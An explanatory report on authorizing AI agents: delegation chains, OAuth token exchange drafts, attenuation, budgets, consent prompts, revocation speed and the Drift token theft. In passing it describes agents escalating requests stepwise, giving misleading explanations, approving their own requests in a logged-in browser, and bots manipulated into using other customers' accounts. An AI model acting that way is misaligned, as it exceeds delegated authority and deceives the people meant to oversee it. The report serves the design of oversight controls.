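Under the draft, an agent may ask its user for confirmation in its own interface, but the user's click doesn't count as authorization until the authorization server issues a grant that reflects it. This is a valuable safeguard because the agent can't turn a misread "OK" in a chat window into permission on its own.

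In March, Sweeney (2026) objected in *Comments on draft-klrc-aiagent-auth-00* that the first version had no method for checking that each party in a chain got its authority from the one above. Sweeney also found no rules for cases where one identity provider vouches for the first agent and another for the second. The July version partly addresses the use of different providers by recommending an OAuth group draft for crossing domains, but it still has no procedure for verifying a chain.

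Only one of the five documents builds a human into the process:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Human principal |
|---|---|---|
| Token Exchange, Jones and colleagues | RFC 8693, Proposed Standard | Optional |
| On-behalf-of-user draft, Senarath and Dissanayaka | Individual draft, expired 27 February 2026 | Required, though the consent screen is optional |
| Actor Profile, McGuinness | Individual draft, April version expired 1 November 2026 | Optional |
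| Actor-chain draft, Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft, expires 17 December 2026 | Optional |
| AIMS, Kasselman and colleagues | Adopted by the WIMSE group | Optional |

### Where the proof runs out

So far the hotel's own server has handled every exchange. Suppose, more realistically, that Ana has an account with the travel company and has never dealt with the hotel. The travel company's server issues a token that names her. Rooms' server accepts it and issues its own, and the hotel's server accepts the second token and issues a third. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes how to do this by repeating the same procedure at each boundary between trust domains. In McGuinness's version too, each domain issues a new token under its own control.

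The booking service now holds a token with the hotel's signature and Ana's name, but the hotel never saw Ana log in. Its server relied on Rooms' server, which relied on the travel company's. If Rooms' server was careless or made Ana up, the final token would look the same. Chiradeep points out that when servers are in different domains, the later one can trust what the earlier one wrote but can't verify that it carried out the checks.

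Signatures at each hop partly help with this. The hotel could check that whoever holds the travel agent's key signed the first step, but it would still need a reason to believe that the key belongs to a real travel company. The companion IETF draft on actor signatures assumes that the parties have already established this trust. That is reasonable between a bank and its suppliers, but much less so for a hotel contacted by a stranger's agent, which is the case where tracing matters most.

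Identifiers also cause problems at these boundaries. The hotel doesn't recognize Ana's account number at the travel company. McGuinness requires a server to treat two identifiers as different parties unless a configured rule connects them, and forbids guessing from similar names. This is prudent, but a valid chain can then end in an identifier that the hotel can't connect to anyone.

The chain also has a gap at its start. The actors sign a verified chain, but Ana is its subject, so she doesn't sign it. The evidence that she delegated anything is still an assertion from the server where she logged in. The delegation credential that South and colleagues proposed in 2025 would help, because the user issues it and the signature covers the permissions. But few people knowingly hold a signing key, so a company's software would probably sign for them.

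In February and March 2026, participants on the OAuth list also discussed a more basic weakness in how servers build chains. RFC 8693 requires a server to validate each credential in an exchange but doesn't require it to check that they come from the same act of delegation. A server could therefore, in principle, sign a record of a delegation that never took place. Jeff Lombardo of AWS, one of the engineers behind AIMS, agreed that the security guidance needs more detail and that someone should standardise actor chains. But Lombardo doubted that Token Exchange needs more mandatory rules and thought each server should judge the risk for itself. Chiradeep answered that this works only if implementers know which risks to judge. Chiradeep knew of no mainstream authorization server that validates the integrity of delegation chains, and argued that the specifications should at least name the threat.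 If each server decides what to check, someone reading the token can't tell from the signature what was checked.

Agents that start on a schedule pose a different problem because nobody logs in or consents. Suppose the travel company runs a nightly job that reserves rooms ahead of festivals. The agent authenticates as itself, and its token names the job or the agent in `sub`. Even if every signature is genuine and every hop is in order, the chain doesn't lead back to a person. The WIMSE architecture would at least make such actions distinguishable from delegated ones, so the hotel would know not to look for a customer, but it doesn't specify whom the hotel should contact instead.

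Some scheduled agents do act on a person's instructions. If Ana asks her agent to check every night for a cheaper room, a refresh token can let the agent keep getting access tokens that name her in `sub` for months. The chain then leads to Ana, who gave the instruction but may have forgotten about it.

### A company at the end of the chain

Most of these drafts in effect allow the principal to be a person or an organisation, since a company usually runs the "system" or "upstream service" named in `sub`. A chain that satisfies them may stop at a company, with no named human. Identifying the company is often enough for a hotel that wants its money back.

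A company's registered name is less useful for two other purposes. If an agent is still making reservations at three in the morning, the hotel needs to reach someone with the authority and the password to stop it, and the name doesn't identify that person. If a regulator wants to know who decided to let the agent hold rooms for invented guests, only the company's own records could show this, and the hotel can't tell from the token whether those records exist.

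Naming a human doesn't necessarily solve this. In McGuinness's main example, an employee called Alice has an agent book a business trip, and `sub` identifies her all the way to the booking company's internal systems. But the trip is for her employer, which should presumably pay if the agent makes a mistake. The employer's server issued the first credential, so that credential's `iss` claim identifies the employer's server. Once another domain issues its own token, the new `iss` identifies that domain's server instead. The hotel may then see Alice's name but not her employer's, even though she may owe it nothing.

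The `sub` field identifies whose authority the agent is using, but people are tempted to read it as also identifying who is responsible. These are the same person for Ana on holiday but not for Alice, and the nightly job uses the authority of a piece of software. A separate field for the responsible party would remove the ambiguity. A company could add a reference to the employee that only it can decode, so the hotel wouldn't need to learn the employee's name.

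### The strongest wording to propose

A participant who wanted the fullest version of the requirement could propose something like this:

> An authorization server that issues a token to an agent MUST include a top-level claim identifying the natural or legal person who answers for the agent's actions, and MUST have verified that person's identity. If that person is an organisation, the claim MUST include a reference that lets the organisation identify the human who authorised or supervises the agent. A server that exchanges the token MUST preserve the claim, add the new actor, and confirm that the credentials it combines belong to the same delegation. When a chain crosses trust domains, each actor MUST sign its own step. A resource server MUST reject a token that lacks the claim or fails these checks.

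A stricter standard that required every token to name a human would probably do harm. Companies would fill the field for their nightly jobs with whichever employee set up the server, and the record would then be misleading as well as incomplete.

Most of the proposed text is compatible with RFC 8693, since a service may already act on top-level claims. The duty to reject a token over a faulty earlier signature fits less well, and the new standard would have to state that, for agents, it changes the RFC's rule. The sentence about the organisation's reference is the hardest to enforce. A server can check whether the reference is present, but no software at the hotel can check whether the company could find the person. Enforcing that would require a contract or a regulator.

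AIMS only combines existing standards, so it couldn't define the new claim under its present approach. The OAuth group would be a more likely place to define it, and AIMS could then require it. In the meantime, a participant could ask the WIMSE group for a smaller change to the July text. The change would require an agent acting on its own behalf to name the organisation that operates it, and would require audit events to always record a responsible party, instead of only "when present".

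The full wording would mean work for almost everyone who runs these systems:

- **Authorization servers** would have to verify responsible parties, carry the new claim through every exchange and compare credentials that they now check separately.
- **Agent developers** would have to give each agent its own identity and key, and request an exchange at each hand-off instead of passing a token along. Chiradeep, who favours approval at each step, concedes that every hop would add a round trip to the server and that an outage there would stop all delegation between agents.
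- **Services** such as the hotel would have to decide which issuers they trust to name a responsible party, and turn away paying customers whose agents come from anyone else.
- **Companies with scheduled agents** would have to find an owner for each one. Until they did, conforming services would reject jobs that have run unattended for years.

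## How can an agent's authority be kept narrow and temporary?

A token can name Ana and still permit far more than she asked for. She wanted one room for three nights. Suppose she also sets a 400-euro budget for the room and a train trip to Porto. These limits are hard to express in a form that services can check, and hard to keep intact as agents pass the work along.

### Scopes, audiences and expiry times

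Scope is the least precise limit, because an agent with the `bookings.create` scope can book one room or forty. Each service defines its own scope labels, and a few broad ones are convenient because developers have less to configure and agents rarely have to stop and ask for more permission.

The audience claim stops a thief from using the hotel's token at the airline, but the thief can still do anything at the hotel that the scope allows.

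Some agents also need a limit on whose account they can touch. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) considers agents that answer customer-support calls. Older phone bots commonly used a service account with access to every customer's data, and named the customer in each request. With that setup, if a language model names the wrong customer, or a caller talks it into using someone else's account, the request still goes through. Under the proposal, the agent asks the caller for personal details, such as a full name, a date of birth and the last digits of a social security number. If the details match a customer, the authorization server issues a token for that customer only. If the model garbles the date of birth, the details will probably match nobody, and the agent will get no token. A fraudster who knows the right details would still get through, as with a human call centre.

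Expiry times limit how long a mistake or theft can continue, and partly make up for slow revocation. Rosenberg and White's example token lasts 15 minutes. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a separate proposal with the same name as theirs, allows tokens that give an agent access to a service on someone's behalf to last at most an hour. Harm can still occur before a token expires, since an agent can reserve forty rooms in well under an hour.

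How well an expiry time limits access also depends on the rules for renewal, since refresh tokens can extend an hour of access to months. Hardt's draft has no refresh tokens, so when a token expires, the agent must go back to the service and then to Ana's "person server", a server she chooses to handle consent and vouch for her. The service or the person server can refuse or reduce the access at that point.

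### Putting Ana's instruction in the token

OAuth has had a more precise option since 2023, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). The client sends a structured description called `authorization_details`, either alongside a scope or instead of one. Each entry has a type, which determines the fields it may contain. With an invented type for hotel bookings, Ana's might look like this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
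  "type": "hotel_booking",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "max_rooms": 1,
  "check_in": "2026-12-18",
  "nights": 3,
  "max_price_eur": 400
}]
```

If the booking service enforces these fields, a request for forty rooms fails.

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, puts a small program in the same field. The program is written in Rego, a language for access rules, and the service runs it against each request as it arrives. In one example, the rule lets an agent add something to a shopping cart if the amount is 50 or less. Scopes are optional in this design, and where present they set an outer limit on what the agent can do.

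Under the draft, the client submits the rule with its request, so the software that Ana wants to restrict proposes its own restrictions. She is also unlikely to be able to read Rego, the language of the rule. The framework includes a signed record of what the server showed her and how she confirmed it. This record could reveal a mismatch between what she saw and the rule, but only if somebody later compares them.

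Hardt objects to structured permissions in general because client and server must agree on every permission type and its fields. This is workable for a single programming interface, but the number of agreements needed grows across thousands of unrelated services. User-Managed Access, an earlier attempt at shared permission vocabularies, stalled because organisations couldn't agree on what the permissions meant. Hardt adds that no rule engine can decide whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip.

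Amounts, quantities and dates mean much the same everywhere, although what counts as reasonable varies. A standard could define those few fields for all services, which would cover most of what Ana said, and leave the rest to each industry.

Precise limits can get lost inside the hotel too, where separate systems may handle rooms and payment. If the booking service forwards Ana's access token to both, each holds a credential that could create other bookings. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an OAuth working group draft, addresses this problem by defining a token that carries the user's identity, the workload's identity and the authorization context between systems as they process a request. The payment system could then check a charge against the booking it belongs to. These tokens work only inside one trusted domain, so they don't help when Rooms' sub-agent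 calls the hotel. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes adding information about the agent. It is an individual draft, and its May version was due to expire on 23 November 2026.

### Narrowing at each step

Attenuation is the rule that each step of a delegation chain may narrow authority but never widen it. Let P(A) be the set of requests that a grant A permits, and T(A) the time at which it expires. A grant B derived from A obeys attenuation if:

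```
P(B) ⊆ P(A)   and   T(B) ≤ T(A)
```

A child grant's permissions are a subset of its parent's, and it expires no later than the parent. Suppose the travel agent may read and create bookings of up to 400 euros until 10:00. It may give Rooms permission to create bookings of up to 250 euros until 9:30. It may not add permission to cancel bookings, even for one minute. If Rooms derives another grant under the same rule, that grant also stays within the travel agent's permissions and expiry time. However long the chain, the last agent can't make a request that Ana's original grant would not have allowed.

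In a token exchange, the authorization server decides whether to narrow the new token, and the service that receives the token can't tell whether it did. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that a service should be able to verify, from the authority it receives alone, that no step in the delegation grants more authority than the one before.

Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers introduced in 2014, show how a holder can narrow a credential without contacting a server:

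1. The hotel creates a token with an identifier and uses a secret key to compute a signature over it.
2. The travel agent adds the line "at most 250 euros". It computes a new signature over that line, using the old signature as the key, and passes on only the new one.
3. Rooms adds "before 9:30" in the same way.
4. The hotel starts from its secret key, repeats the calculation through every line and compares the final signature. It then checks that the request meets each condition.

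Rooms can't delete the 250-euro line, because it would need the signature from before the line was added, and nobody can work out that signature from the later one. But only a party with the hotel's secret key can verify the token, so this method suits a hotel checking tokens it issued itself. A credential from another company needs public-key signatures instead.

Attenuation also doesn't ensure that the first grant was sensible. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes CAPMAS, a system that chooses scopes by how well their meaning matches the task and then issues Macaroons. The cryptography prevents agents from widening a scope later, but if the system chose too broad a scope at the start, every agent down the chain may inherit it.

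Hardt's draft keeps the rule that access further down the chain may not outlast the token it depends on, but does not require that access to be a subset of the earlier permissions. In Hardt's example, a flight-booking service asks a payment processor to charge a card. The traveller could never have called the processor directly, so a strict subset rule would block an ordinary purchase. The person server is supposed to judge each step instead.

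The example works only if permissions are written as a list of technical operations. If Ana's grant is "spend up to 400 euros on this trip", a 260-euro charge falls within it, whoever makes the call. The booking company's authority to use the processor comes from its own contract, not from Ana. A rule would survive the objection if it covered only what she delegated and, where possible, stated it as effects.

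Hardt sets stricter rules for sub-agents in the narrow sense, which are helpers from the same provider as their parent. The parent must obtain every token for the sub-agent, the person server checks each request against the parent's grant, and a sub-agent may not have sub-agents. Rooms belongs to another company, so the looser rule would apply to it.

### Two limits of 400 euros

Suppose the travel agent gives Rooms a credential to spend up to 400 euros on the hotel, and gives a second company, Rails, a credential to spend up to 400 euros on the train. Neither limit exceeds Ana's, so both obey attenuation. Rooms books a suite for 400 euros and Rails buys first-class tickets for 400 euros. Every check succeeds, but Ana has spent 800 euros in total, and with five such sub-agents she could have spent 2,000.

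The definition compares each grant only with its parent, not with other grants from the same parent, and it doesn't count repeated use. If the limit applies to each request, Rooms alone could make two 400-euro bookings, and an agent limited to one room per request could still send forty requests. The hotel can prevent this on its own by counting how often an agent uses each grant, but it can't track what Rails spends on trains.

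The travel agent could split the money and give Rooms 250 euros and Rails 150. If each seller counts its own sales against the credential it receives, the total stays within 400. But a fixed split can rule out trips that fit the budget. A room at 260 euros and a train at 90 would cost 350 together, yet Rooms couldn't book the room. The limit also depends on the travel agent dividing the money correctly, since a hotel that receives a 250-euro credential can't tell whether the agent has issued three more like it.

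The alternative is a running total that covers both purchases, which means that somebody has to keep it and both sellers have to consult it. Even then, if Rooms and Rails each check the balance at the same moment, both find 400 euros available and both go ahead. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, a white paper from the payments and identity company ChainIT, describe this failure and a remedy. Their system sets money aside in one indivisible step before it authorises a payment. For Ana, this would work as follows:

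1. Rooms proposes a payment of 260 euros. The system finds 400 available, reserves 260 and leaves 140, all before it looks at any other request.
2. It issues a short-lived credential for that exact payment, which works once.
3. Rails proposes a payment of 180 euros a moment later. Only 140 remains, so the system refuses.

If Rooms' payment fails, the system should return the 260 euros to the balance, or Ana's trip will stall with the money unspent.

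Zhou and Zhang mention two research systems that also track budgets. ToolFence checks whether an agent's calls stay within an assigned budget. Bounded Agents keeps a session's history, permissions and budgets, and refuses forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the system admits actions one at a time, which ChainIT's reservation step is meant to ensure.

Hardt's person server logs every request an agent makes to it during a "mission", an optional description of the whole task that the person approves. That log wouldn't give a reliable total of the agent's spending, because the server handles requests for tokens, not purchases. One token could cover several purchases within its one-hour lifetime, and the server would have a record of them only if the agent reported them. The budget in Hardt's example mission is also just a phrase in ordinary prose, "around $5k".

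A shared total also conflicts with Reece's requirement that a service be able to decide without calling the organisation where the authority originated. Such a call takes time, fails when that organisation's systems are down and reveals where the agent is being used. None of Reece's ten requirements mentions a combined total. The conflict is often milder for money, since sellers already contact a card network before most sales. A prepaid card with 400 euros on it would have stopped the second purchase. Sending emails and deleting records usually involve no equivalent check, so a total across several services would need a new system that all of them depend on.

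### Asking for more partway through

An agent with narrow permissions needs a way to request more, called step-up authorization. In the Model Context Protocol, a service that receives a token without the necessary scope rejects the request and specifies the missing scope. The client then requests a new token from the authorization server.

*MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes how WunderGraph, a software company, implemented step-up authorization. It quotes the protocol's security advice to start with low-risk reading and discovery and to request only what each operation needs. When the company followed this advice, it hit an endless loop. Its client didn't accumulate scopes, so each new permission replaced the earlier ones, and the next operation failed because it needed a permission the client had just lost.

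Under the protocol's July 2026 revision, clients should keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for more, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. The revision also documents how clients can request refresh tokens, which suit long tasks. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they allow an agent's authority to grow and never shrink. An agent that starts the morning with read-only access might by evening hold every permission it has needed so far, and keep them overnight.

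The client's first request can also be too broad. If the service doesn't specify which scopes it needs, the Model Context Protocol normally has the client request every scope the service advertises, because a general-purpose client can't judge which ones matter. Services also don't have to use these rules. Authorization was optional in the protocol's draft before the July release.

Step-up of this kind also doesn't help when the agent already has the permission. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a production database using a permission its user granted three hours earlier. The request proceeds because the scope is sufficient, and the protocol has no standard way for the service to check whether a human still agrees.

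Reece's tenth requirement addresses that case. A grant could carry a condition that a person must approve any payment above 300 euros when it is made. Rooms could lower the threshold to 200 but could not remove the condition, and a hotel whose software didn't recognise the condition would have to refuse the payment. Ana's approval would cover one exact action, such as paying this hotel 380 euros for these nights, and would work only once. If the price rose to 390, Rooms would have to ask her again. Because the approval names the hotel, the hotel can enforce the single use from its own records, which avoids the shared-total problem.

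Rosenberg and White likewise require human approval before an agent gets a higher-privilege token. In their example, a company employee approves a transfer of funds, rather than the caller.

These measures don't constrain an agent that can get access another way. Reece acknowledges that if an agent runs with the principal's own credentials, no record can prove that someone other than the agent gave the approval. For example, an agent working in Ana's logged-in browser might click the approval button itself.

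| Proposal | Main limits | When a person approves | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-organisation requirements, Reece | Each step passes on a subset, which the service can verify | Before each action of a designated kind | Individual draft, expires 4 March 2027 |
| Integration framework, Liu and colleagues | A rule the service runs on each request | When the authorization server asks for consent | Individual draft, expires 7 January 2027 |
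| AAuth, Hardt | Scopes for one service, with one-hour tokens | When the person server decides to ask | Individual draft, expires 29 March 2027 |
| AAuth, Rosenberg and White | A token for one customer only | Before a higher-privilege token | Expired in April 2026 |
| Model Context Protocol, July revision | Scopes, which accumulate | When the agent needs a new scope and the server asks for consent | Published |

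### When people approve everything

All five proposals rely on somebody reading a request before approving it, so all are vulnerable to the consent fatigue NIST warned about. Hardt describes a subtler problem, in which an agent gets a modest request approved and then expands it in steps that each seem too small to refuse. Suppose Ana approves 400 euros, and then agrees when the agent asks for 60 more for breakfast, 80 for a river view and 90 for better train seats. She has approved 630 euros, which she might well have refused at the start. Hardt recommends that the server show the original description and every accepted change each time it asks, so that Ana sees the 630-euro total as well as the latest 90. The recommendation is only a SHOULD, and Hardt concedes that an agent could get the same result with a series of separate tasks.

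The agent's explanation of a request can also mislead. Rosenberg and White require the authorization server to show the agent's stated reason word for word, alongside the service's own descriptions of the permissions. Hardt requires the server to mark clearly which text came from the agent. Ana can also ask the agent a question, such as why it needs to change her calendar, but the answer comes from the same agent that is requesting the permission.

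Approval rates alone would not test these arguments about how people are likely to behave. If users approve 95% of requests, they may be clicking without reading, or their agents may mostly ask for reasonable things. A better experiment would mix in requests that users ought to refuse, such as a booking in the wrong city, and compare how often users refuse them on the third prompt of the day and on the thirtieth. For over-broad grants, the useful figure is the share of an agent's permissions that it never uses. The survey figure on shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues cite is suggestive but indirect evidence. A shared key must carry enough permission for the program that needs the most, but the figure doesn't show how much of that permission the agents use.

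Fewer prompts would probably help more than better-worded ones. Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to reduce them. MiniScope works out which permissions a proposed plan needs, so a user could consider them together. Prudentia steers the agent towards plans that need fewer approvals. Janus applies the user's standing rules first and sends only the remaining cases to an assistant, which can consult the user. Hardt's missions have a similar purpose, and the draft allows an AI system to take over the reviewing. That would spare Ana the prompts, but a misleading explanation might fool the reviewing system as easily as it fools the agent.

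### Can anyone set limits on an open-ended task?

The main objection to narrow grants is that nobody knows in advance what an agent will need. Zhou and Zhang consider this a basic difficulty of the field. They note that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates authority, and the agent may discover a resource or choose a different tool only after seeing some results. Ana can't list the hotels her agent should contact, because finding them is part of the job.

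The usual reply is to start with a narrow grant and approve more as the plan takes shape. This works well for travel, because searching for rooms mostly involves reading, and by the time the agent needs to spend money it can name the hotel, dates and price. Ana can then approve that specific booking instead of giving the agent general permission to book things.

The reply is weaker in other cases. An agent preparing a report from company records might send them to an outside service for processing, which can do harm even in the exploratory phase. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission to read a record doesn't include permission to send it elsewhere. An agent that works overnight may have nobody to ask, so it must either wait until morning or hold broader permission from the start. A task with hundreds of small steps would bring back the habit of approving everything.

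The objection applies to rules that require a complete list of operations in advance, but not to limits on results. Ana doesn't know which hotel she wants, but she knows the city, the dates and her 400-euro budget. The owner of an overnight job usually knows roughly how many records it should change and which deletions it should never make. Users can set such limits at the start of almost any task and still let the agent choose its own steps. They can then require approval only for payments above a threshold, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

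### Wording to propose

A participant in the standards process could propose this:

> An agent's access token MUST work at only one service and expire within one hour. An authorization server MUST NOT renew the agent's access past an end date that the principal approved. A credential derived from another MUST NOT permit more or expire later than the earlier one, and the service that receives it MUST be able to verify both limits. This rule does not cover authority that an intermediary holds independently of the principal. If a grant sets a total limit, such as a sum of money or a number of records, it MUST identify who keeps the running total, and a service MUST reserve its share with that party before acting. Permission that a person approves for a single action MUST NOT be added to the agent's standing permissions.

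The one-hour limit matches Hardt's, and many deployments could adopt it by changing a setting. The end date would probably matter more, since without one, refresh tokens make short lifetimes almost meaningless. Hardt's missions can have an end date, and the person server must then issue only tokens that expire by that date, but a mission without one runs until somebody completes or revokes it.

The requirement to verify that authority has been narrowed is harder to meet, because an ordinary exchanged token doesn't contain the earlier grant for comparison. The rule on totals is the hardest to meet. It could apply first to payments, where a card issuer or bank can track the running total.

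The last sentence would require a change to the Model Context Protocol, whose July revision has clients include earlier scopes whenever they request additional ones. A client could comply by keeping a one-off permission in a separate token and discarding that token after use.

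## How fast can an agent's authority be withdrawn?

Suppose that at 9:00 Ana changes her mind about Lisbon, logs in to her hotel account and removes the travel agent's access. The authorization server deletes its record of her approval, and she sees a message that the agent can no longer use her account. But the token the server issued to the agent a moment earlier still works.

Ana changed a record at the authorization server, but the booking service doesn't consult that server, so the token still passes all of the service's checks. Blackburn and colleagues note that a signature and an expiry time cannot show whether anyone has revoked a credential since it was issued. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, likewise describes a token as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the server issued the token. According to *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (2026), the two solutions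 are to send services separate evidence of the revocation or to make credentials so short-lived that services don't need it.

### Five remedies and what they cost

RFC 7009, from 2013, defines a revocation endpoint for OAuth, an address where a program can send a token to cancel it. The endpoint takes few resources to run, but the request has to come from the client that holds the token. A well-behaved travel agent can therefore give up its access in a standard way, but Ana has to rely on whatever page the authorization server offers, and the hotel's night manager has no standard way to request revocation. Servers must support revoking refresh tokens, but support for revoking access tokens is only recommended. Revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but a service that checks signatures offline will accept the last access token until it expires.

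Under RFC 7662, the booking service can check with the authorization server whether each token is still active, a process called introspection. Revocation then takes effect almost immediately, but every request requires a second network call, and the service can't check tokens when the authorization server is down. Services can reduce these calls by caching answers, although a cached answer can go out of date, just as a token can.

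A token status list is a signed file in which the issuer records each token's status in one or two bits. Each token contains the file's address and its position in that file. At one bit each, a million tokens take 125 kilobytes before compression, so the hotel can download the whole list every minute and look up tokens locally. A cancelled token still works until the hotel next downloads an updated list. *SoK* (2024), a survey of digital identity systems, notes that such lists spare issuers from constantly reissuing credentials, but somebody has to run the infrastructure that publishes them.

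The authorization server can also notify the hotel directly that an agent's authority has been withdrawn. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a common format for security notices between organisations, and its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines notices for specific events, such as a revoked session. A notice may arrive within seconds, but the sender must know whom to notify. That is easy inside one company and much harder when the agent chose the hotel by itself. If the notice doesn't arrive, the token keeps working and the hotel has no sign that anything is wrong.

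The last remedy is to issue tokens that expire within minutes and refuse to renew them once the grant has ended. Kasselman and colleagues present short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation, and NIST wants agents' credentials to be as short-lived as the agents often are. The issuer has to handle many more renewals, and if it is down for longer than a token's lifetime, every agent that depends on it stops. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that a token can outlast its task or expire partway through it. Frequent renewal needn't worsen consent fatigue, because software can renew a token every five minutes without Ana noticing.

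### Forty minutes and 12,000 calls

Delegation can stretch these delays considerably. Suppose that the travel agent passes work to Rooms, Rooms passes it to a wholesaler's agent, and the wholesaler's agent passes it to a payment agent. Each of the four holds a token that lasts ten minutes, and each token can be exchanged for the next until it expires. If Ana cancels at 9:00, just after the travel agent gets its token, the worst case is this:

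1. The travel agent's token works until 9:10.
2. Just before 9:10, Rooms gets a token in exchange for it, which works until 9:20.
3. Just before 9:20, the wholesaler's agent gets one that works until 9:30.
4. Just before 9:30, the payment agent gets one that works until 9:40.

With four tokens that each last 10 minutes, the cancelled authority can remain usable for up to 40 minutes. If one agent at a time makes five calls a second, that allows 12,000 calls (5 × 2,400 seconds). Under attenuation, where no token may outlast its parent, all four tokens stop working by 9:10, which limits the total to 3,000 calls (5 × 600 seconds). In general, a chain of *n* tokens that each last *L* minutes can run for *nL* minutes without this rule and *L* minutes with it. The rule works without a revocation message or contact between the companies.

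The worst case assumes that the servers handling the exchanges have no record of Ana's cancellation. If the server where she cancelled handles every exchange, it can refuse the first one. This often isn't possible across companies, because another company's server may check only the token's signature and expiry time. The Token Exchange standard by Jones and colleagues treats each exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. Deployments may pass revocations along, but the standard doesn't require it.

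The number of unauthorised calls also depends on the agent's speed. Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, multiplies an agent's call rate by its token's lifetime. During a one-minute delay, a person making one request a second could make 60 unauthorised calls, while software making 10,000 a second could make 600,000.

Parakhin proposes limiting a credential by number of uses instead of by time. After, say, 50 operations, the agent has to go back to the authority, which refuses if someone has revoked the grant. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but can't exceed it. In a simulated comparison with an agent making 100 calls per time step, a 60-step expiry allowed 6,000 calls after revocation, periodic checking allowed 2,400, pushed notices allowed 500 and the use limit allowed 50. These figures follow almost directly from the delays Parakhin chose, so they illustrate the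 formulas and don't measure how real systems perform. The limit also applies to each credential separately, so five sub-agents could make 250 calls in total.

The number of calls an agent makes is a poor measure of the damage it can do. An agent making five calls a second could reserve forty rooms in eight seconds, and deleting a database may take only one call. It makes more sense to vary the check with the action. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends validating an agent's identity every time it performs a critical operation. Blackburn and colleagues give each piece of evidence a maximum age that depends partly on the risk of the transaction. The hotel could let an agent look up prices with a ten-minute token but check with the issuer before confirming a booking.

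### The theft of Drift's tokens

A large revocation in August 2025, prompted by a theft rather than a misbehaving agent, shows where delays can occur in practice. Salesloft, which makes the AI website chat agent Drift, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' Salesforce accounts, where those customers kept sales and support records. A client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. Google's account of the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the thieves used the tokens to copy customers' data from 8 August until at least 18 August. SC Media puts the number of affected organisations at more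 than 700.

One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The detailed timeline that Cloudflare (2025) published, together with Google's account, gives this sequence, in UTC:

- **12 August, 22:14:** an intruder logs in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account with a stolen credential.
- **17 August, 11:11:56 to 11:15:18:** the intruder copies the text of Cloudflare's support cases.
- **20 August:** Salesloft, working with Salesforce, revokes all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens there.
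- **23 August:** the two companies notify Cloudflare.
- **25 August:** Cloudflare disables the Drift user account and revokes its client secrets.
- **28 August:** Google confirms that the thieves also took tokens for Drift's email integration and had used them on 9 August. It revokes those as well.

Twelve days passed between the first known theft of data and the main revocation, nearly all of them before anyone knew there was something to revoke. Salesloft said in its notice of 20 August, quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), that it had detected the problem that day, so slow revocation technology doesn't explain the delay. Revocation would have had to take effect within three minutes and 22 seconds of the start of the copying to save any of Cloudflare's support cases.

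Thieves had taken the tokens from Salesloft by the end of June, and the tokens still worked more than five weeks later, so they were either long-lived or renewable. Setting a firm end date on the original grant, or tying the tokens to a key the thieves didn't have, might have helped more than a faster way to cancel the grant.

The revocation also disconnected every honest customer along with the thieves, and it did nothing about the data the thieves had already taken. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen support text and had to replace them all, although it saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

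### Must every sub-agent stop?

Ana would presumably expect that removing the travel agent also stops Rooms and every agent Rooms has delegated work to. Engineers call this cascading revocation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes one method, in which each token refers to its parent token and the service checks every token in the chain back to the first. Cancelling one token therefore invalidates all the tokens below it, but the checks take longer as the chain grows.

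*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites another method, heartbeats, in which a parent agent must regularly prove that it is still running. If the proofs stop, its sub-agents lose their authority after a limited "zombie window". A network fault that blocks the parent's proofs would presumably have the same effect.

Cascading revocation to sub-agents is hardest when agents narrow credentials offline, as Macaroons allow, because the issuer may not know which sub-agents exist. South's white paper for the OpenID Foundation calls revocation across such delegation chains "largely unsolved", a phrase Parakhin quotes.

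A sub-agent may also have more than one principal. Suppose Ana is travelling with her friend Ben, each has an agent that has asked Rooms to hold the same room, and either friend's permission is enough. If Ana cancels, a cascade that stops everything below her grant stops Rooms, although Ben still wants the room. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) calls this over-revocation. The opposite error, under-revocation, would occur if Ana were the only customer and the travel company's cascade covered only its own agents, so that Rooms carried on after she cancelled.

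VERA avoids both errors by revoking an "edge", meaning one delegation from one party to another, and then working out who depended on it:

```
T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)
```

When a principal or agent cancels a delegation, every agent that no longer has an unbroken chain of delegations from an original principal must stop. If Ana cancels her delegation, the agent Rooms keeps working because it is still connected through Ben. Without Ben, Rooms must stop, along with any agent at any company that depended on Rooms for its connection.

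When cancellations happen at the same time, the system has to remove all the cancelled edges before it calculates which agents lose authority. If Ana and Ben both withdraw and the system calculates each cancellation separately, it finds the other friend's chain intact both times, and Rooms keeps acting without any authority. In tests on nearly 40,000 sets of cancellations in random graphs, calculating them separately missed at least one agent about 21% of the time.

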